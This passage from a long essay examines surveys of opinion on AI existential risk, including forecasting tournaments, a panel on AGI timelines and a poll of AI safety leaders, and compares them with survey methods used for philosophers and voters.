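Even an answer to this question would barely narrow the disagreement between Blake, the reluctant skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, widening the gap. If it did not, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move, narrowing it. When the two results are weighted by how likely the pair considered them, the gap shrinks by only about one percentage point out of 23, or roughly 5%, mostly because Yael would become less worried if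 METR did not find the abilities.

Probability theory gives a reason to expect small effects among the skeptics. If a person's current estimate is p and a discovery would raise it to q, they can give that discovery at most a p/q chance, because otherwise their current estimate would already exceed p. Someone at 0.1% who would move to 1% can therefore think the discovery at most 10% likely. Recruiting people with extreme estimates makes it easier to see which questions divide them, but it also limits how much any one answer can be expected to move them.

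The groups would also change their forecasts in response to different evidence. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed by 2030 that someone had solved it in theory, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would not change. Skeptics gave more weight to demonstrations. A positive finding from METR would raise their median tenfold, to 1%.

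For each group, the most informative question about events before 2030 was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The skeptics would learn most from a shift among superforecasters, and the concerned group from a shift among well-known alignment researchers. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their P(doom), the median skeptic would ignore it. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were treating their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but it means a camp that begins as a set of beliefs can also work like a network, whose members give more weight to news from people they trust.

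The two groups' forecasts did not overlap on one longer-term question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance, compared with 2% for the median skeptic. Ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. The concerned group split six to five, and the six found the growth reassuring because it would suggest that people could control very powerful AI. Two participants with the same label and the same growth forecast could therefore disagree about whether the growth would make catastrophe more or less likely.

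These conditional forecasts were unreliable. Concerned participants spent about ten minutes on what they would think if AI killed people in two incidents of increasing size by 2030, and their median estimate of catastrophe in that case was 37%. When they spent about an hour on a similar question, their median was 17%. Each group had only 11 people, so small differences between cruxes mean little.

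Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the large disagreements concern the longer term. They list four:

- How long AI will take to go far beyond human abilities in every relevant field.
- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- Whether killing every human will remain difficult even for an advanced AI.
- How well society will respond to the danger.

The first is mostly about takeoff, the second about alignment, and the fourth partly about coordination. Descriptions of the camps seldom mention the third, but it mattered a great deal to the skeptics. Someone could be pessimistic about the other three and still think extinction unlikely because people live in so many remote places.

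### The same people over a thousand years

The skeptics expected AI to become very capable, although the word "skeptic" suggests someone who doubts this. Their median probability that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%.

The skeptics expected a much longer wait between that milestone and AI's dominance. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some skeptics argued that a few important tasks would still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and that AI would need far better robots to gain power over the physical world. They also thought that people might develop powerful AI and then decide not to use it widely.

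At one participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a broader group of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale.

| Period | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
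| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The institute took each median separately, so the periods don't add up to the totals.)

The skeptics' median forecast for the 22nd century was four times the concerned group's, so the labels would have been reversed if the institute had asked only about that period. The concerned participants presumably expected the matter to be settled, one way or the other, well before then, so their lower median doesn't show optimism about the distant future.

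The two groups' forecasts were closer when the question covered lesser disasters and a longer period. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median forecast for existential catastrophe before 2100 was about 170 times the skeptics'. Including lesser disasters, with the same deadline, cut the ratio to less than 5, and then extending the deadline to a thousand years cut it to 1.3. The definition of disaster therefore affected the ratio more than the deadline did. In percentage points, however, broadening the definition widened the gap from about 20 to 27, and only the longer deadline narrowed it, to 10.

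A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project agreed with the concerned group about most things but thought human extinction perhaps one-fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general. Someone with those views would seem much less concerned in a survey that defined the risk as extinction than in one that defined it as catastrophe.

Nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as 2450, and most evidence on superforecasters' accuracy comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. The forecasters' answers about the next thousand years are therefore very weak evidence about what AI will do. They are better evidence of what the two groups disagree about, which is largely how soon things might go wrong and how badly.

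A government deciding what to do in the next decade has good reason to care whether the chance of a disaster before 2100 is 35% or 7.6%, and the labels "skeptical" and "concerned" are informative about that difference. They mislead only when readers mistake a forecast about the period before 2100 for a general opinion about whether AI is dangerous.

### Who was left out

The skeptics came from a much broader tournament. According to Hadshar, 169 forecasters took part in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which lasted four months. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

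In the follow-up project, skeptics had to give estimates below 1%, and the institute expected concerned participants to put the risk of existential catastrophe, a slightly broader category than extinction, above 10%. The median AI expert in the tournament was therefore too worried to count as a skeptic and probably not worried enough for the concerned group. The experts' estimates also had no obvious gap in the middle. Apart from two much lower answers, the 29 AI experts' estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 were spread roughly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase.

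The gap between the two groups' medians is thus largely a result of how the institute chose participants. Even if nine out of ten experts had given estimates between 1% and 10%, the institute could still have found 11 people on each side. The equal group sizes don't show that the field is evenly divided, just as a medical study that compares 100 patients with 100 healthy people doesn't show that half the population is sick.

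Medical researchers use that design because it is an efficient way to look for causes, and the Forecasting Research Institute had a similar reason. People with strong and opposite views are more likely to have thought about why they hold them, and a large gap makes it easier to see which beliefs differ. People with forecasts of 3% and 5% might have spent eight weeks discussing differences that were mostly noise. But the project can't show whether people in the middle accept half of each side's argument, are torn between the two, or reason in some other way. The institute says that the groups "are not monoliths" and proposes looking for schools of thought within each.

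### A panel instead of two teams

The institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is better suited to describing the whole range of opinion. It began in June 2025 and collects monthly forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The institute chose the experts for their standing in computer science, industry, economics or policy and did not sort them by P(doom), so people with intermediate views can take part. However, the experts are not a random sample of AI researchers.

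In the first results, experts disagreed widely, and many fell in between. The median forecast was that AI would discover the drugs behind 25% of sales of newly approved medicines in the United States in 2040, while the top quarter of experts forecast about 50% and the bottom quarter about 10%.

Professional labels explained little of this. The institute compared the four kinds of expert and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters were also indistinguishable from experts on 69% of the questions about AI progress, and when the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. The panel's questions were mostly about progress rather than extinction, so this doesn't contradict the 2022 results. But a journalist who knew only that someone was an economist, or worked for an AI company, would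 have little basis for guessing their forecasts.

The panel also used categories of its own. One early question described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a helpful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between the two.

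A middle option improves on two camps, but each scenario still combines several predictions. If AI outcompeted every programmer by 2030 but still wrote mediocre novels, panelists would have to choose the scenario that this mixed result most resembled, and could not answer "none of these".

### What "23%" meant

The institute originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. In November 2025, a critic pointed out that the question had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the closest match in December 2030, not how probable each scenario was. On average, panelists predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one, leaving about half for the moderate one.

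A predicted share of the vote is different from a chance of winning. A forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure the candidate will win.

The mistake matters for camp labels because the same 23% could come from an intermediate view or an uncertain one. One panelist might expect moderate progress with a few striking achievements, and be confident that 23% of colleagues would call it rapid. Another might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone would choose the rapid scenario, and a 77% chance that nobody would. Both would answer 23% if they gave the average share they expected. But the first would consider an unmistakably rapid outcome very unlikely, while the second would think it likely enough to prepare for.

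The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its wording the same month. The correction also weakened the institute's comparison of the panel with the heads of AI companies. Those executives had predicted what AI would be able to do, whereas the 23% was a prediction about how experts would later describe it.

### The panel's dates for AGI

In spring 2026, the panel answered a question about AGI that also depended on a future vote but did ask for a probability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human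 labor.

Assuming AGI by that standard arrives before 2100, the experts' median arrival date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, and their median date was slightly earlier, 2047. It would have been a mistake in this case to assume that the superforecasters were the skeptics.

"AGI by 2050" is an easy headline to take from these figures, but it leaves out the condition. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% gives only about a 40% chance by 2050. By the same rough method, the chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (Medians from separate questions don't combine exactly, so these are approximations.)

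The range from 2039 to 2065 describes uncertainty within the experts' forecast, not disagreement among them. An expert with this range thinks today's students could plausibly spend most of their careers alongside AGI or retire before it arrives. Like Lifland's, this forecast fits neither "short timelines" nor "long timelines".

The answers may also have become outdated quickly. The panel responded between April 20 and May 11, before the acceleration that led the AI 2027 team to move its dates earlier. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

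Because the panel questions the same people repeatedly, it can show how individuals' views change. In 2025 and 2026, panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale in which level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among experts who answered both times, the average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06. Some individual estimates changed more. Across all participants, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

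The institute plans to use standard clustering algorithms to look for schools of thought in the panel's forecasts. Baldassarri and Gelman have warned about such methods, so the institute will need to test for gaps between the schools before it names them.

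## Differences among 59 leaders in AI safety

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small conference for people who lead work on existential risk, meaning threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In February 2026, before that year's summit, the organizers asked attendees for their forecasts, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. Ollie Rodriguez, who ran the survey, reported the results in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026).

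These leaders' estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, though an outsider would put nearly all of them in one camp. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%.

The label "AI safety leader" does suggest a minimum level of worry. The least worried leader in this group was about as worried as a typical AI researcher, judging by the 2023 survey of AI authors, where the median answer to a similar question was 5%. Above that level, the label narrows down a person's likely answer very little. A leader who answers 14% thinks humanity will probably survive the century in control of its own future, while one who answers 95% is almost sure it won't.

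The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, but Rodriguez also reports a "secondary cluster" at 50% and above, including nine people who gave 70% or more. This cluster may not reflect two distinct groups. People like round numbers, and "50%" is a natural answer for someone who has no idea. With only 59 respondents, a bump at 50% could also easily appear by chance.

### Timelines and P(doom)

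The leaders agreed much more closely about when AGI would arrive. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it that way. The median leader thought there was an even chance of AGI by 2033. Half of the dates fell between 2031 and 2036, and all fell between 2027 and 2045.

Leaders who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one answer that the other accounts for, which here is about 6%. Someone who guessed the group's average risk for every leader would typically be off by about 24 percentage points, and also knowing each leader's AGI date would reduce that to about 23. By the formula applied earlier to Field's survey, someone who knew whether a leader's date was in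 the earlier or later half of the group could correctly guess 58% of the time whether that leader's risk estimate was in the higher or lower half.

Even this weak correlation is uncertain. For a random sample of 59 people, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly −0.48 to just above zero, so the true correlation could be moderate or zero. At −0.48, dates would still account for less than a quarter of the variation in risk.

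This may seem odd, since less time before AGI means less time to work out alignment, but a forecast Lifland made in about 2022 helps explain it. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 60% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 55% if it arrived in the 2030s, 50% between 2040 and 2060, and 45% later. A delay of several decades lowered his estimate by only 15 points.

Lifland reached these numbers by considering three ways things could go well. Alignment might be fairly easy, in which case it would hardly matter when AGI arrived. Alignment might be hard but researchers might solve it mostly through technical work, and he thought extra years would help most in this case. Or governments and companies might slow AI development enough for the technical work to succeed. He wasn't sure whether later AGI would make this third outcome more likely, because the companies leading by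 then might care less about alignment.

The middle half of the summit's AGI dates, 2031 to 2036, falls within one of Lifland's periods. Leaders who reasoned as he did would give nearly the same risk for any of those years, so the difference between 14% and 50% would have to come from something else. A likely source is disagreement about how hard alignment is. In memos for the summit, some attendees thought that alignment could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with the worrying signs in recent models. Others thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be disastrous if the models were more capable. They also disagreed about whether having AI do the alignment research was a strategy or just a hope. The published results include no question about how hard alignment is, though the answers would probably have been a better guide to P(doom) than the date of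 AGI.

A commenter on Lifland's forecast pointed out that expecting AGI to come late is different from learning that it will. The commenter's P(doom) would have been below 50% if they had shared the researcher Ajeya Cotra's later timelines. But when asked to suppose that AGI would arrive in 2042, they partly imagined strange histories, such as a frightening accident in 2025 followed by a 15-year ban that ended when North Korea built AGI. Those histories seemed more dangerous than a world in which AGI was simply hard to build. The commenter was fairly confident that risk would be very high if AGI came soon, but very unsure about the risk if it came later. If many leaders think this way, those with short timelines will give similarly high estimates while the others' estimates vary widely, and a single correlation would hide this pattern.

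The definition of AGI may also have weakened the link, because it included physical jobs. One respondent said their dates would be one to three years earlier for computer work alone, since robots were likely to be the limiting factor. A leader could therefore expect dangerously capable software in 2030 but still give 2036 as the date for AGI, because they expected robots to take until then to do the work of barbers and builders.

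The correlation between timelines and P(doom) might well be stronger in a more varied group. All 59 leaders expected AGI by 2045, which leaves at least 55 years for something to go wrong before the survey's cutoff of 2100. Someone who expects AGI in 2150 has a good reason to give a low risk by that date, whatever they think about alignment. The result is therefore good evidence about people who already work on existential risk, but it doesn't show that timelines are irrelevant to P(doom) among AI researchers in general.

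Leaders can also give similar dates for AGI while being very unsure of them. One commenter argued that the survey understated how uncertain AGI timelines are, citing forecasts from January 2026 in which Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence were 168 years apart and Lifland's were 137 years apart. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that those ranges described one person's beliefs, whereas the survey compared many people's medians. He was right, and the survey provides little information about how uncertain each leader was. It included a question about the year by which AGI had a 25% chance of arriving, and the median of the 48 answers was 2030. But it had no question about a 75% date, so a leader who answered 2033 might be confident of AGI by 2040 or might think it could take another century.

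### What respondents meant by disempowerment

Some of the disagreement about risk was about the meaning of "permanent human disempowerment", which several respondents explained in conflicting ways. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another excluded futures in which people deliberately hand over to a successor species that keeps many of their values. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, but added that it might not make the future bad. A fourth found the term hard to define and asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

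Two leaders can give the same answer about different outcomes. Suppose Dana and Emil both answer 25%. Dana counts any transfer of control to AI as disempowerment, while Emil excludes a voluntary transfer to AI that shares human values.

| Future by 2100 | Dana | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are extinct | 5% | 20% |
| AI is in control and few human values survive | 5% | 5% |
| People have handed control to AI that shares their values | 15% | 40% |
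| People are still in control | 75% | 35% |
| Answer to the survey question | 25% | 25% |

The survey would record Emil and Dana as agreeing exactly, even though Emil thinks extinction is four times as likely as Dana does and doubts that people will still be in control in 2100.

A similar effect appears within Shlegeris's own views. He put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his fellow researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks a takeover would lead to literal human extinction about a quarter of the time. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 9% chance of extinction from a takeover in that decade. A journalist could quote either percentage as his P(doom), and the two would give very different impressions of him.

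The question didn't mention AI either. One respondent thought complete extinction would be fairly hard to bring about and put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed. That answer is a forecast about the century, and reporting it as a P(doom) from misaligned AI would be misleading.

The question also doesn't make clear whether "human disempowerment" includes a small group of people using AI to seize power, perhaps by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. The leaders wanted to see more work on this scenario than on any other. Such a state would disempower nearly everyone, but people would still be ruling, so two leaders who fear it equally could give very different answers.

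### Where timelines did predict a preference

The survey also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or fewer resources into various problems, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled takeover by humans averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more resources put into it. Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger outsiders most associate with the AI safety camp, averaged −0.14.

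On resources for misaligned AI, dividing the leaders by their timelines did help. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially toward fewer. The average near zero therefore hid a disagreement, and a leader's AGI date was a reasonable clue to their side. The survey didn't collect reasons. Perhaps leaders with shorter timelines thought the work had to happen soon or not at all, while the others thought it already had enough money for now.

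The evidence for this split is fairly thin. The short-timeline group had at most 29 members, since the median date was 2033, and the report gives no reason for the 2032 cutoff. Jan, a critic who commented on the survey, thought that respondents had understood the question in different ways. Some may have wanted every budget to grow, while others may have imagined dividing a fixed total, where more for one problem means less for another. One respondent said they had mainly marked up the problems that seemed most neglected. A leader could therefore answer "less" for misaligned AI while still considering it the greatest danger.

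Leaders who wanted more work on misaligned AI also did not necessarily want more alignment research. When leaders chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14. The top fields were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and US-China relations. Describing AI safety leaders as people calling for more technical research would therefore be wrong for most of this group.

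The list of problems had no entry for a slowdown or halt. One respondent said they would have added one and marked it "much more", because every plan for going at full speed looked so fragile. Without that entry, nobody can tell from the results how many of the 59 belonged in Tegmark's Camp A or Camp B.

### The critics' own clusters

Jan's main complaint was that the organizers had invited people who already thought alike. Jan described their views as something like "EA/Constellation/Trajan House", after effective altruism and two shared offices, in Berkeley and Oxford, where many people with those views work. Jan guessed that this cluster accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organizers' reading list also included widely read memos in which prominent members of the cluster urged more attention to AI-enabled takeovers by humans. Jan thought that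 polling the attendees afterward and reporting what "leaders and key thinkers" agreed on mostly amplified voices that were already prominent.

Rodriguez accepted that an event about existential risk selects for certain beliefs but thought the memos had mattered less than Jan suggested. The organizers recommended some memos at first, then soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Many people had probably completed the survey before reading them, though Rodriguez didn't have full data. Comparing early answers with late ones would help show how much the memos mattered. They are a much better explanation for the +0.78 than for the spread in P(doom), since reading the same material should make people's answers more alike.

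Another commenter, titotal, noted that selection also affects the dates given for AGI, because people who think AGI is far off have less reason to make a career of AI safety. Few AI ethicists would go to a summit on existential security. The survey shows that even a selected group can disagree widely about P(doom), but because of this selection it can't show the range of opinion among everyone who worries about AI.

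Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, listed five clusters that he thought were distinct from the one Jan had described:

- MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute
- PauseAI, the campaign group
- academic machine learning
- "multi-agent/sociopolitical" safety, in which he put both Jan and himself
- Anthropic, which he considered more favorable to racing

An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented. Ngo was more interested in whether the organizers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each cluster, such as Yudkowsky for MIRI and probably Holly Elmore for PauseAI. He expected the summit to do moderately well by that standard. He also objected to calling everyone at such a large gathering a leader, since he thought each cluster had only a few real thought leaders.

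The people who criticized the survey for its narrow view of the field also described the field in clusters, and their clusters mix different kinds of categories, as journalists' do. Ngo's list includes a policy aim, a profession, a research topic and an employer. He acknowledged that the sociopolitical cluster wasn't well defined yet, and he didn't claim that people in the Anthropic cluster shared a coherent worldview.

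Still, this is a sensible use of labels. A pollster can sample every region of a country without assuming that everyone in a region votes the same way. The precaution is worthwhile as long as the regions differ somewhat on average, and some evidence suggests that Ngo's clusters do. In the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a 2021 survey of 44 people in the field, one reader reported correctly predicting that people at MIRI would give much higher estimates than everyone else. If the summit had few people from MIRI, its median of 25% may be lower than a broader group of safety leaders would have given.

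Inviting the fiercest critic from each cluster would improve the arguments at the summit, but a survey of those critics would exaggerate how far apart the clusters are, much as the Forecasting Research Institute's two teams did by design. To estimate what the field believes, a survey would need ordinary members of each cluster and a rough estimate of each cluster's size. The only such estimate anyone offered was Jan's 30%, which was a guess.

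### Seventeen interviews from 2023 and 2024

An earlier project, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), had already concluded that AI safety was more split on important questions than outsiders might infer. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer asked 17 experts how human-level AI might arrive, how it might lead to disaster and what to do about it. The interviewer met more opposition to the standard views than expected.

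Seven of the experts at least partly accepted the usual story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Six favored interpretability research as a way to reduce the risk, and two viewed it negatively. These numbers are minimums, because the interviewer didn't raise every subject with everyone. The sample included nobody from MIRI, so it probably understated the range of opinion.

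The interviews better show how individual views fit together. Alex Turner would have preferred slower AI progress, but he opposed calls for a pause because he thought they were a panicked response to baseless theories. He pointed out that language models usually do what people mean, whereas older arguments assumed AI would take instructions too literally. He expected that if an AI ever took over, it would be because a person had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. She was more worried that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power, and she put the chance of that at about 5%. She therefore wanted companies to release their models openly, though many of her colleagues feared that this would help terrorists.

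Daniel Filan thought the most likely catastrophe was that AI systems would come to run the economy and people would end up in something like a wildlife preserve, perhaps Australia, with no say over anything outside it. He counted this as an existential catastrophe even though no one would have to die. The Forecasting Research Institute's narrower definition would exclude it.

People inside the field also misjudge one another's views. In another older survey, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, alignment researchers generally did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly believed that most of their colleagues did.

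## Recording people in between: philosophers, voters and a template for AI views

Middling answers are as hard to interpret in surveys of philosophers and voters as in surveys of AI researchers, but the people who run the first two kinds of survey have worked on the problem for longer. In philosophy, the main solution has been to offer respondents more answers. Political scientists have instead looked for patterns across many answers from the same person, which is difficult.

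### Philosophers who choose neither side

PhilPapers, an online database of philosophical research, surveyed professional philosophers in 2009 and 2020. David Bourget and David Chalmers, who ran the surveys, wrote questions that look like invitations to pick a camp, such as "God: theism or atheism?" But a respondent could accept a view or merely lean toward it, and PhilPapers' *The Survey questions* also lists these options from 2009:

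- accept both views, or reject both
- accept an intermediate view, or another alternative
- say that the question is too unclear to answer
- say that there is no fact of the matter
- say that they are agnostic or undecided
- say that they don't know the issue well enough
- give some other answer, or skip the question

These options let people with intermediate views answer differently from people who are uncertain, and they let people who reject the question say so. Boaz Barak, who thought the 2025 superintelligence statement was too vague to act on, could have ticked "too unclear" instead of leaving readers to interpret his missing signature.

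In 2020, 1,785 philosophers completed the survey, about 23% of those invited. On free will, 59% of those who answered accepted or leaned toward compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier events determine everything they do. About 13.5% gave an answer outside the three main positions or combined several of them. PhilPapers' *Free will* breaks this group down: 4.6% were agnostic, 2.6% had an alternative view, 2.5% found the question too unclear, 2.2% combined views, 1.0% thought there was no fact of the matter, and 0.7% gave some other answer. If the only other option had been "don't know", readers might have taken the whole group for undecided, though only about a third were agnostic.

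On some questions, more people chose neither side than chose either. One such question was about two theories of time. According to the A-theory, there is an objective fact about which moment is the present. According to the B-theory, events are only earlier or later than one another, and "now" just refers to the time of speaking, as "here" refers to the place. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in PhilPapers' *Survey Results*.

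| Answer | Philosophers | Share of all 1,785 |
|---|---|---|
| A-theory only | 279 | 16% |
| B-theory only | 401 | 22% |
| Another answer, including combinations | 443 | 25% |
| Skipped, or not familiar enough | 662 | 37% |

Someone who counted only the philosophers who picked one theory could truthfully report that the B-theory led by 59% to 41%, but those philosophers made up only 38% of the respondents.

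Averaging the answers can easily hide this detail again. PhilPapers publishes scores in which accepting a view counts as 100, leaning toward it as 75, leaning toward a rival as 25, and rejecting it as 0. "Agnostic", "too unclear" and "no fact of the matter" all count as 50. The average would therefore be 50 if every philosopher were agnostic, or if half accepted the view and half rejected it.

The number of people a survey records in the middle also depends on how easy it is to give a mixed or intermediate answer. The 2020 survey made it easier to endorse several answers. Among philosophers who took part in both surveys, the share who chose neither classical nor non-classical logic alone rose from 34% to 40%. Some may have changed their minds, but the new format could also explain the rise.

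Even professionals' answers can depend on the order of the questions. Bourget and Chalmers asked whether one ought to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Among philosophers who chose a side, the share in favor was 78% or 89%, depending on whether this question came before or after one about pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. They found no clear order effect in nine other pairs of related questions, so an effect this large is probably unusual.

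Survey answers can show how often one philosophical view accompanies another, though PhilPapers agrees with critics that no set of answers can capture a philosopher's views.

### Correlated views without large clusters

Some philosophical views are closely correlated. Philosophers who believed in God were much more likely to think that design explains why the universe is suited to life (a correlation of 0.72), and less likely to think that the mind is physical (−0.52). Even the second correlation is stronger than most of those in the AI surveys. Belief in God accounts for about 27% of the variation in answers about the mind (the square of −0.52).

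Across the whole survey, though, the links were weak. Bourget and Chalmers looked for a few underlying dimensions that might account for 101 answers. The first accounted for 12.3% of the variation and the second for 8.8%. If the answers were unrelated, each dimension would have accounted for about 1%, so philosophers' opinions have some structure. The first dimension seemed to combine belief in objective moral facts with belief in knowledge that doesn't come from experience.

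By a rough calculation, a two-camp label based on that first dimension would give a reader little information about a philosopher's views. Suppose two equal camps produced the dimension, and every question divided philosophers evenly and separated the camps equally well. A reader who knew a philosopher's camp could then predict their answer to a given question about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

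Bourget and Chalmers also grouped the answers by how strongly they correlated and found some small clusters but no large ones. These were clusters of views, like Field's two worldviews, so they can't show whether philosophers themselves fall into schools.

One professional label predicted belief in God very well. Among those who chose a side, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. Studying religion may persuade some people that God exists, but believers probably also have more reason to study it. Similarly, people who already worry about AI have more reason to study its safety.

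### Moderate scores and immoderate opinions

Political scientists often give a voter one score, based on how many of the voter's answers to yes-or-no questions are liberal and how many are conservative. Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argues that such a score measures how consistently people take one side but is a poor measure of how extreme their positions are.

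A voter with an extremely liberal view on one issue and an extremely conservative view on another gets a score in the middle, even though the voter's views are mixed rather than moderate. Boris, the hypothetical researcher, likewise averaged 5 with scores of 9 and 1.

Voting records can also make a moderate look extreme. Good Authority's *The real extremists are American voters, not politicians* describes a hypothetical member of Congress who supports civil unions but opposes gay marriage, and who wants to help the poor buy health insurance but opposes Obamacare. Both positions are just right of center. If the only votes are on gay marriage and Obamacare, this politician votes conservative both times and looks as conservative as possible.

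AI surveys can do the same to a mildly concerned researcher. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 2%, would like slightly slower progress and favors light regulation could answer yes to "Is extinction a real risk?", "Should AI progress slow down?" and "Does AI need new rules?", which would give them the highest possible doomer score even though all three opinions are mild.

Broockman gives another example, in which a politician represents five voters and votes on five issues. Each voter is liberal on three issues and conservative on two, but in different combinations, so that liberals outnumber conservatives three to two on each issue. A politician who always follows the majority casts five liberal votes, and so appears more liberal than any of the voters. To look more representative, the politician would have to vote against the majority on two issues, and any two would do. Similarly,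 a campaign group that agreed with most AI researchers on every question could look more extreme than any individual researcher.

Broockman instead asked about degrees. He surveyed Americans on twelve issues, with seven concrete policies for each. Policy 3 was the typical Democratic position, 5 the typical Republican one, and 4 lay between them. Policies 1 and 2 were more liberal than almost any Democrat in Congress would support, and 6 and 7 were more conservative than most Republican politicians' positions. Research assistants cataloged the positions of all 100 senators to place the parties on this scale.

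On a typical issue, about 30% of respondents chose one of the two most liberal policies, but almost nobody did so on every issue, so most people's averages were close to 4. People with middling scores were no more likely than others to support moderate policies. The most educated and politically engaged people tended to hold the most moderate policy views but looked the most extreme on the usual scores. If AI researchers are similar, those who have thought hardest about the subject may look most like camp members because their answers are more consistent.

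A question about AI policy could follow the same design:

1. Ban superintelligence permanently.
2. Halt frontier development until it is safe to resume.
3. Slow development through a coordinated agreement.
4. Impose binding safety rules without aiming for a slowdown.
5. Require companies only to disclose what they are doing.
6. Add no new rules.
7. Use public money to speed development up.

Olle Häggström would presumably choose policy 2 and Dario Amodei policy 3, though both would support a slowdown. Yann LeCun opposes a slowdown, which rules out the first three policies but leaves four very different ones.

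### Sorting the middle into three types

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Moderates*, tried to find out why so many Americans give a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. They used surveys from 2010 to 2018 with more than 285,000 respondents in total, and sorted people into three types:

- People whose opinions fit a single scale from liberal to conservative. Fowler and colleagues call them Downsians, after Anthony Downs, who described voters this way. A Downsian can be liberal, conservative or moderate.
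- People with real opinions that don't fit the scale, called Conversians after Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that most people's opinions are not organized by ideology.
- Inattentive people, who answer as if at random.

Their method relies on moderates giving a predictable mix of answers. A moderate on the minimum wage would oppose abolishing it, which is the liberal answer, and also oppose raising it to $15 an hour, which is the conservative one. Someone who supports both abolishing it and raising it is probably not paying attention.

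Suppose a survey has three questions, arranged so that the conservative answer is least popular on the first and most popular on the third. If everyone answers without error, anyone who gives the conservative answer to one question will also give it to every later question. With L for liberal and C for conservative, the scale allows only LLL, LLC, LCC and CCC. The other four patterns, such as LCL, don't fit. Both LLC and LCL have two liberal answers and one conservative answer, but only LLC looks like a moderate position on the scale.

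Real people make mistakes and have the odd unusual opinion, so Fowler and colleagues work with probabilities. For a Downsian, the chance of a conservative answer to a question is

Λ(β(x − α)).

Here x is the person's position on the scale, α is the position at which the two answers are equally likely, and β measures how sharply the question divides people. Λ turns any number into a probability. For example, Λ(0) is 50% and Λ(2) is about 88%. For Conversians, the probability depends only on the question. For inattentive people, it is always 50%.

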